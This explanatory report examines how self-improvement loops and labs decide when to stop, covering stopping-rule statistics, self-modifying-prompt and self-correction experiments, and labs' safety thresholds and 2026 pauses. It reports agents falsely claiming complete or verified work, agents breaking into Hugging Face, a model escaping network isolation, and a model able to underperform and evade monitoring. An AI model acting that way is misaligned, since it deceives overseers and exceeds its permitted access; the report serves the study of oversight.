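The stopping rules may never have stopped a run. The paper reports 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 problems, so every run seems to have used its full budget. It gives the share of problems that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It also reports 117 regressions for one problem, which is impossible in 20 cycles if each cycle counts at most once.

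The paper also proposes using the ratio of quality gained to drift to decide when to stop, but this ratio is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The reported average for truthfulness is 0.60, while dividing the average gain by the average drift gives 0.07. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but a gap this large needs an explanation. The rules may still be useful. Testing them would require running the same problems with and without each rule, and recording when the rule triggered and what later cycles would have gained or lost.

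### One run under three rules

A hypothetical run of the company's coding agent illustrates how much the choice of stopping rule matters. The agent has a target score of 95% and keeps the version with the best score so far. In round 7, it writes a reusable test script.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 70 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
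| True quality | 70 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 94 |

Here is where each rule would end the run:

| Rule | Last round | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: a score of at least 95 | 9 | 95 | 92 |
| Plateau: three rounds without a new best score | 6 | 85 | 83 |
| Budget: 12 rounds | 12 | 97 | 94 |

The target rule stops one round too early because the score overstates the agent's quality. The plateau rule stops just before the new script would have helped. Waiting for four rounds without progress instead of three would have avoided this, but the loop would then have run until at least round 15. The budget rule gives the best result of the three, but only because the budget happened to be 12 rounds. With a budget of five rounds, the agent would have ended at 83.

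Combining the rules as SAHOO does, so that the first to apply ends the run, would stop this agent at round 6. Engineers could instead review the run when it plateaus, checking whether the agent has been trying variations with the same tools or is about to gain a new one, before deciding whether to continue.

Saving every version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive largely does, makes the exact stopping point less important. The company could run all 12 rounds, test the saved versions on new bugs and install the best. It would need thousands of bugs to tell the version at 95 from the one at 94, but far fewer to rule out the one at 83. But the archive would not help if the target were a safety limit, because the company would already have built and run the versions that exceeded it.

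## Language models that decide when they are finished

A designer who doesn't know how many rounds of improvement a system needs can let the system's language model end the loop. This doesn't require a target score or a fixed number of rounds, but the stopping rule is only as good as the model's judgment of its own work.

### Six models that could stop at any time

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt and repeated these steps:

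1. The model reads its current prompt and a note from the version before it.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
4. It adopts the draft, rejects it and tries again, or declares that no further change would help. The declaration ends the run.

A run also ended if it reached 20 versions. Each run used one of three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal, "happiness" asked the model to make itself happier, and "improvement" asked for a better version of the model and let it decide what "better" meant. All three said that stopping was acceptable. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The table shows how many runs the models ended themselves and what share of their drafts they rejected.

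| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
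| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |
| All | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 | 30.4% |

Of the other 23 runs, 19 reached the limit of 20 versions. Grok-4's three improvement runs broke off at version 18 or 19 because of a technical limit on how much text the model could take in. The last was a GPT-4o improvement run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions to see whether it would eventually stop by itself, but GPT-4o still hadn't declared itself finished. Nobody knows whether the other 22 runs would have ended by themselves. One of Grok-4's happiness runs stopped at exactly version 20, so it would have counted as a failure to stop if the limit had been slightly lower.

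Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is clearly true of the two Claude models, which always stopped, and of GPT-4o, which almost never did. But without the Claude models, the totals for the three instructions are 9, 3 and 1 stops out of 12, so the instruction greatly affected how often the remaining models stopped as a group. They hardly ever stopped under the instruction that most resembles a real self-improvement task.

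The two models that rejected the most drafts also stopped most reliably, but the link is weak, since Gemini-3 Pro rejected nearly half its drafts and ended only two runs. The way runs end may also explain part of the link, because a model that writes several drafts, rejects them all and then stops will have a high rejection rate.

### Changes that changed little

The models that kept going made different kinds of changes. In the long run, GPT-4o's prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 kept all eight sections of version 49 and replaced words like "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic". In its note on the change, GPT-4o called it a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 made tiny additions. For example, it described adding "health literacy" to a list as "a genuine step forward".

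Gemini-3 Pro kept replacing its whole persona. In one happiness run it started as the Weaver, switched to the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and later returned to both. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 kept adding statements that it was allowed pleasant states, such as liking how it works, until one prompt reached 2,813 words.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping repeated rewriting once the changes have stayed small for several rounds. In its experiments, texts changed a lot at first and then only a little. This rule would probably have ended two of Grok-4's improvement runs at around version 10, when consecutive prompts had almost the same vocabulary. It would not have stopped GPT-4o, because two consecutive prompts typically shared only about half of their combined vocabulary. The amount of rewriting is therefore a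 poor measure of progress.

### The blind audit

To check whether the adopted changes had improved the models' answers, Stroganov audited a sample of changes from the improvement runs. For each change, he took a question that the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and if the verdicts disagreed, the answers counted as indistinguishable. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available at the time of the audit.

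| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 had adopted changes that it judged harmful in a blind comparison. It often preferred the old prompts' answers because they were shorter and more concrete.

GPT-4o disagreed with itself on all 20 pairs when the order was swapped. A judge that picked at random would disagree with itself about half the time, so the chance of 20 disagreements in 20 pairs would be about one in a million. GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. The result does not show whether its changes made no difference or whether it was unable to detect differences that a better judge would have noticed. In either case, it had no reliable way to decide when to stop.

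The Claude models did best, but 9 of their 11 wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Together they made only three later changes, which won two of six comparisons, lost two and tied two. For the other three models, a first prompt never beat having no prompt, though there were only four such comparisons.

### Does an early stop show good judgment?

The Claude models may have stopped at the right time, but the audit can't show that they did. A model that declared itself finished after every first change, without running any tests, would also have stopped in all nine runs. Judging whether a run stopped too early requires knowing what further changes would have achieved, and a run that ends after one or two versions leaves almost nothing to examine.

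In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped because it had found no clear failures in 19 varied scenarios. But a fault that appears in 5% of conversations has about a 38% chance of not appearing in 19 independent tests. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 371 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In its own tests, the model found no loss compared with a 50-word version. Without an outside standard, we can't tell whether the words it cut were useless.

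There is some evidence that the Claude models tested more carefully. They averaged 14 and 18 test conversations per version, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the improvement runs, Opus put the same question to two versions of its prompt 13 times, while GPT-4o never did so in 531 conversations. But careful testing didn't always lead a model to stop. Grok-4 reused 37 questions to check that earlier gains had survived, yet it never ended an improvement run. In their 631 notes and declarations about their changes, none of the models considered that a result might be due to chance.

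The experiment is too small to give precise rates. A model that stops in 37% of runs would stop in all three about 5% of the time, so even three out of three is weak evidence. Each model proposed its own changes, tested them and served as the judge in the audit. Hidden instructions from the companies that run the models may also have influenced when they stopped. Claude helped write the paper, which Stroganov acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Newer models have since replaced all six. Most importantly, the experiment had no external quality target, so it shows which models stopped but not whether any of them had become good enough.

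### When the correct answer ends the loop

If a task has known answers, researchers can measure how well a model decides when to stop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that are now several generations old. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds of correction. In one version, the loop ended as soon as the answer was correct. Some earlier studies that reported large gains had used the same rule. In the other version, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

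| Model | Questions | First answer | Correct answer ends the loop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
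| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The reported gains thus relied on the correct answers. A loop that stops once the answer is correct can't make a correct answer wrong, but it can still fix wrong ones. CommonSenseQA is multiple choice with five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess from the options not yet tried would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better.

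When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to keep revising its answers to the mathematics problems, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also tested two other models with three wordings of the request to review an answer, and accuracy fell every time. They conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

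A model is seldom needed when the correct answers are already known. Programming is a partial exception, because a test can show that a repair works without containing the repair itself, so a coding agent can use the test result to decide when to stop revising.

Gains from revision can also come from a poor first attempt. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, one model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. One of the test tasks was to write a coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original instruction didn't clearly require all of them, but the feedback step included a check for missing ones. When they repeated the test, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first instruction, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

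Their conclusion applies only to reasoning. They think models may be better at judging whether a text is inappropriate or has the right style, so a model might know when to stop revising in those cases.

### When another round does more harm than good

More recent models also have trouble finding their own mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and the model could revise its answer or stop at each of up to five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points from revision and finished at 31.3%. When models were told which criteria they had failed, most of the large ones scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The feedback and the final score used the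 same checklist, so these gains show that the models could fix faults that were pointed out to them. They rarely found the faults unaided, which left them no good way to tell when their answers needed no more revision.

However, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that several small models kept correcting wrong answers as they revised further, and changed few correct answers to wrong ones.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a formula that can account for both results. Let b be the probability that the current answer is correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it spoils a correct one. One more round then changes the probability of a correct answer by

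(1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the expected gain from fixing a wrong answer, and the second is the expected loss from spoiling a correct one. The change is positive only if b is below α/(α + β), so the rule is to stop once b reaches that level.

The more accurate a model's current answers are, the harder it is for another round of revision to help. At 70% accuracy, revision is worthwhile if the chance of fixing a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times the chance of spoiling a correct one. At 95.5%, GPT-4's initial accuracy on school mathematics, the ratio has to exceed 21.

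In practice, the system must estimate all three quantities. Wu, Shen and colleagues estimate α and β from up to 300 pairs of original and revised answers, each labelled right or wrong, and b from eight votes by a language model that checks the current answer. They also propose a cautious rule that doesn't need these estimates and replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more votes than the old. These are the percentages of correct answers in three of their tests on school mathematics. The hard settings used a deliberately unsuitable prompt for revision.

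| Setting | No revision | Five rounds | Estimated stopping point | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, Qwen model | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Hard, Qwen model | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Hard, Llama model | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the hard setting with the Qwen model, five rounds of revision turned most of the correct answers into wrong ones. Stopping at the estimated point prevented this, but the result of 72.2% was not clearly better than making no revisions. With the Llama model, the votes barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the estimates failed badly. The cautious rule stayed close to the result without revision, but it gained less in the favourable setting.

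A fixed confidence level would not work as a stopping rule either. In the settings that Wu, Shen and colleagues measured, the level at which revision stops being worthwhile ranged from 29% to 95%. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct is worth revising if the level is 95%, but should be left alone if it is 29%. Setting the level still requires correct answers, but only for a sample of problems.

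Cost is another reason to stop. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that each round of revision brings a smaller gain than the last but adds about the same cost. Under these conditions, a single threshold is enough to decide when to stop, and using one did better than running a fixed number of rounds. Stopping late here wastes money but, unlike in the hard settings, doesn't lower quality.

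### When an agent reports that it has finished

Coding agents usually end a task by reporting what they have done. If this report also ended an agent's improvement loop, it would need to be accurate. The available tests of such reports' accuracy use ordinary tasks, not self-modification, but they cover newer models than Stroganov's experiment did.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed to have reviewed everything. The test was lenient, since an agent was counted as having read a file if it saw one line that appeared in no other file. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times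 as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Models differed in whether they admitted that a review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues used an agent's record of actions, rather than its report, to determine which files it had read. A company could use the same method to check that its coding agent had run all 100 test bugs.

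Even an agent that runs its checks may draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that one agent had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases it noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test program. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had sent its work to the wrong branch of the project.

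To measure how often a claim of success is false, a study must include successful attempts as well as failed ones. *CodeActionBench* (2026) includes both, in 75 attempts per model to control a robot. The agents decided when to end each attempt and couldn't see the official verdict. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 34.2%. Overall, Astra was right in 54 of its 57 claims of success, and Opus 5 in 36 of 49.

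These proportions depend on how difficult the task is. If Opus 5 succeeded only 10% of the time and its tendency to make false claims stayed the same, about three quarters of its success claims would be false. A self-improving agent is in a similar position early on, when it is far from its target, so its early claims to have finished deserve the least trust.

Some agents make the opposite mistake and fail to report that they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that had to reach a goal in a simulated environment and then report it. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. A self-improving agent with this fault might keep changing a version that had already met its target and make it worse. The company could guard against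 both mistakes by testing the coding agent on new bugs whenever it declares itself finished, and every ten rounds in case it never does.

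## Developers' thresholds for halting self-improvement

An AI company that uses its models to build their successors runs a self-improvement loop. Researchers and coding agents propose changes, the company chooses which to keep based on test results and managers' judgment, and each new model helps build the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published thresholds for this loop. These are safety limits rather than quality targets, so the most dangerous error is failing to notice that a model has crossed one.

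| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as crossing | Full automation of AI research, or a fivefold speed-up | A sustained twofold speed-up due to AI | Much faster progress, or full automation of a research team |
| Who measures it | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff |
| What must stop | Development, until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Nothing unconditionally | Large deployments, until a review |
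| Who can enforce it | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | The company | The company |

### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest instruction to halt. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and it sets two thresholds for self-improvement:

- High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.
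- Critical: the model can fully automate AI research and development. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. Either indicator is enough.

OpenAI must tighten security at the High threshold but can continue development. At the Critical threshold, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, which weakens the requirement because the company can end the halt itself.

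The lagging indicator also comes late. In the framework's example of a fivefold speed-up, a new generation arrives every four weeks. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would build about four generations before confirming that the pace was too fast. The leading indicator should give earlier warning, but it is vague. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework has no criterion for distinguishing such models from a superhuman research scientist.

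OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but had apparently not published a new version by the start of December.

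### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, put the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or just researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the test is now whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, did not report such an acceleration.

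Crossing the threshold now has weaker consequences. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. It also pledged to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic dropped that pledge in Version 3.0 and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review (AiNews, *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*). Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary.

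Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, uses thresholds called "critical capability levels". It defines these as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way if nobody took precautions. The September 2025 version had two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

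Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews from external releases to large internal deployments of models that reach these levels. This makes sense, since a model that speeds up research can be dangerous without being released. But "substantially" is not quantified. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the latest changes overall but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment.

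### Work, speed and who gets the credit

A company can measure how much research its models do or how much faster the research goes, and the two measures can give very different results. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work is as good as a day of a person's, OpenAI has four times as much research labour as its staff alone. That seems to be more than the High threshold describes.

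Research does not necessarily go four times as fast as a result. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, with researchers working for 50 and waiting for experiments for the other 50. More labour shortens only the 50 days of work.

| Research labour | Days per project | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Original level | 100 | 1 |
| Twice as much | 75 | 1.33 |
| Four times as much | 62.5 | 1.6 |
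| Unlimited | 50 | 2 |

Even unlimited labour would only just reach Anthropic's twofold threshold, and it could produce OpenAI's fivefold speed-up only if labour had originally taken at least 80 of the 100 days. A model could therefore take over every researcher's job without crossing a speed threshold. OpenAI's leading indicator would cover that case if it were properly defined.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI. Suppose it is 2.4 times as fast as before, partly because the company has bought more chips. If the chips alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast, AI accounts for the remaining factor of 2 and has reached Anthropic's threshold. If the chips account for a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for only 1.6, which is below the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, so the company has to estimate AI's contribution, and it has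 a commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Its own models did the rating. If a rater wrongly credits Claude with one in ten of the tasks that people led, it will report about 26% when the true share is 18%. A consistent error like this affects the trend less than the level, but a stopping rule depends on the level. If Anthropic replaces the rater with a newer model, part of the trend may also come from that change. The index doesn't measure speed, and Anthropic isn't obliged to stop when the index reaches a particular value.

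Direct tests of a model's research ability can also mislead because the model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable released model, could do this undetected when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. There is little evidence that Astra does so uninstructed. Still, the possibility matters for any limit that depends on test scores. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must either find tests that overcome the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

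### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its self-improvement loop several times between July and September 2026. The first pause came after its agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The reasons below come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, for September, from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account.

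| When | What OpenAI paused | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Possible Critical cyber capability |
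| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | To gather more evidence of alignment and improve security |
| 11 days in September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had bypassed network isolation and gained limited internet access |

OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

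No self-improvement threshold seems to have played a part in these pauses. They were ordered from outside in response to misbehaviour or weak security, and were meant to end once the safeguards improved. OpenAI's explanations concern break-ins, cyber capability, alignment and monitoring. The closest they come to citing self-improvement is a remark in August that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made work on safeguards more urgent.

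OpenAI has improved its enforcement. Under the procedure it described in August, it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research run's model output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to decide when to give that order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual projects don't have to implement their own shutdowns. This is a sound design for the same reason that the coding agent's stopping rule belongs outside the folder the agent can edit.

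Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, although its policy no longer included its earlier pledge to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The written rules were a poor guide to what either company did, since Anthropic paused without a firm promise to do so and the company with an explicit halt clause for self-improvement paused for other reasons.

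### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI has applied its Critical rule once, in cybersecurity, where the instruction to halt is almost the same as the one for self-improvement. A model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

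It was hard to judge whether a model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought that if the attack on Hugging Face didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had rated its newest released model at the time only High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

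The framework did not forbid this, but it required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

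This is reasonable evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, but not that Astra meets a standard set in advance. The published framework describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. It seems to have decided what a Critical model would need while preparing one for release. The statistical gates described earlier require designers to freeze the test before they see the results, because otherwise they can adjust it to suit the candidate.

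The same could happen with self-improvement, where the pressure would probably be greater. A model that can automate AI research would be extremely valuable to the company deciding whether to halt, and it could help write the safeguards needed to end the halt.

### Stopping alone or together

The main argument against a voluntary halt is that rivals will carry on. A company that stops may lose its lead to a less careful one without making the world much safer. Self-improvement may also continue across the remaining laboratories as a group, even if it would die out within each one alone. Anthropic's condition about a significant lead reflects this argument. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival, and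 does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The argument is stronger against long halts than short ones. A company six months ahead of its rivals would lose about 6% of that lead by stopping for 11 days. But a halt of the same length loses more progress as development gets faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, claims that OpenAI could train most of GPT-6.1 within a week, in which case 11 days is longer than it takes to produce a new version.

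If two companies are level, neither has a lead that would let it pause without falling behind. Suppose each company values pausing together at 3, racing together at 1, racing while the other pauses at 4, and pausing while the other races at 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer to pause together. If they had an agreement and each could check that the other was keeping it, they could choose between pausing together for 3 and racing together for 1.

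An open letter made this basic case for coordinated pacing in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took it up in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

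OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further in one respect by proposing limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, even for a system that is perfectly aligned with human intentions. This is close to a true stopping level for self-improvement, but the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and OpenAI names no initial level. OpenAI also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. It mentions the "real competitive cost" of its September pause and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

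### A shared measure of capability

For these thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N tokens and the model gave the ith token a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) traces OpenAI's proposal to a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for shared measures of progress.

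Unlike a benchmark of 100 tasks, perplexity doesn't reach a maximum score just as models become interesting. But it is hard to compare between laboratories, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, and another splits it into 500 and gives each a probability of 1/16. Both give the whole passage the same probability, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Companies could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character, though they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

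Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would miss the gains made by the self-improving coding agents too. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, never changed its language model, so the model's perplexity stayed the same while the agent improved. A limit on perplexity could halt the training of larger models while agents went on improving their own tools. The other evaluations would have to detect the improvements that perplexity misses.

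For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models reliably. Such a rule might already have delayed Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Who can check

OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold has had even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that GPT-5.5's system card listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement, and recommends that independent bodies, not the companies, decide when a model has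 crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has since given four organisations access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The arrangement also helps OpenAI meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

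Courts and regulators also have some power. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. This penalty is small compared with the value of a frontier model, and a company can rewrite its framework. California has since sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may force OpenAI to disclose more about how it makes safety decisions, but it concerns the conduct of models and managers rather than the pace of automated research.

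OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If the documentation included a measurement of how much AI had sped up the company's research, every run would begin with a check on self-improvement. An outside evaluator would need records of staff time, computing power and the dates of past advances to measure that speed-up. The four organisations already have access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, but none of the tasks OpenAI has announced for them includes measuring how fast its models are improving their successors.
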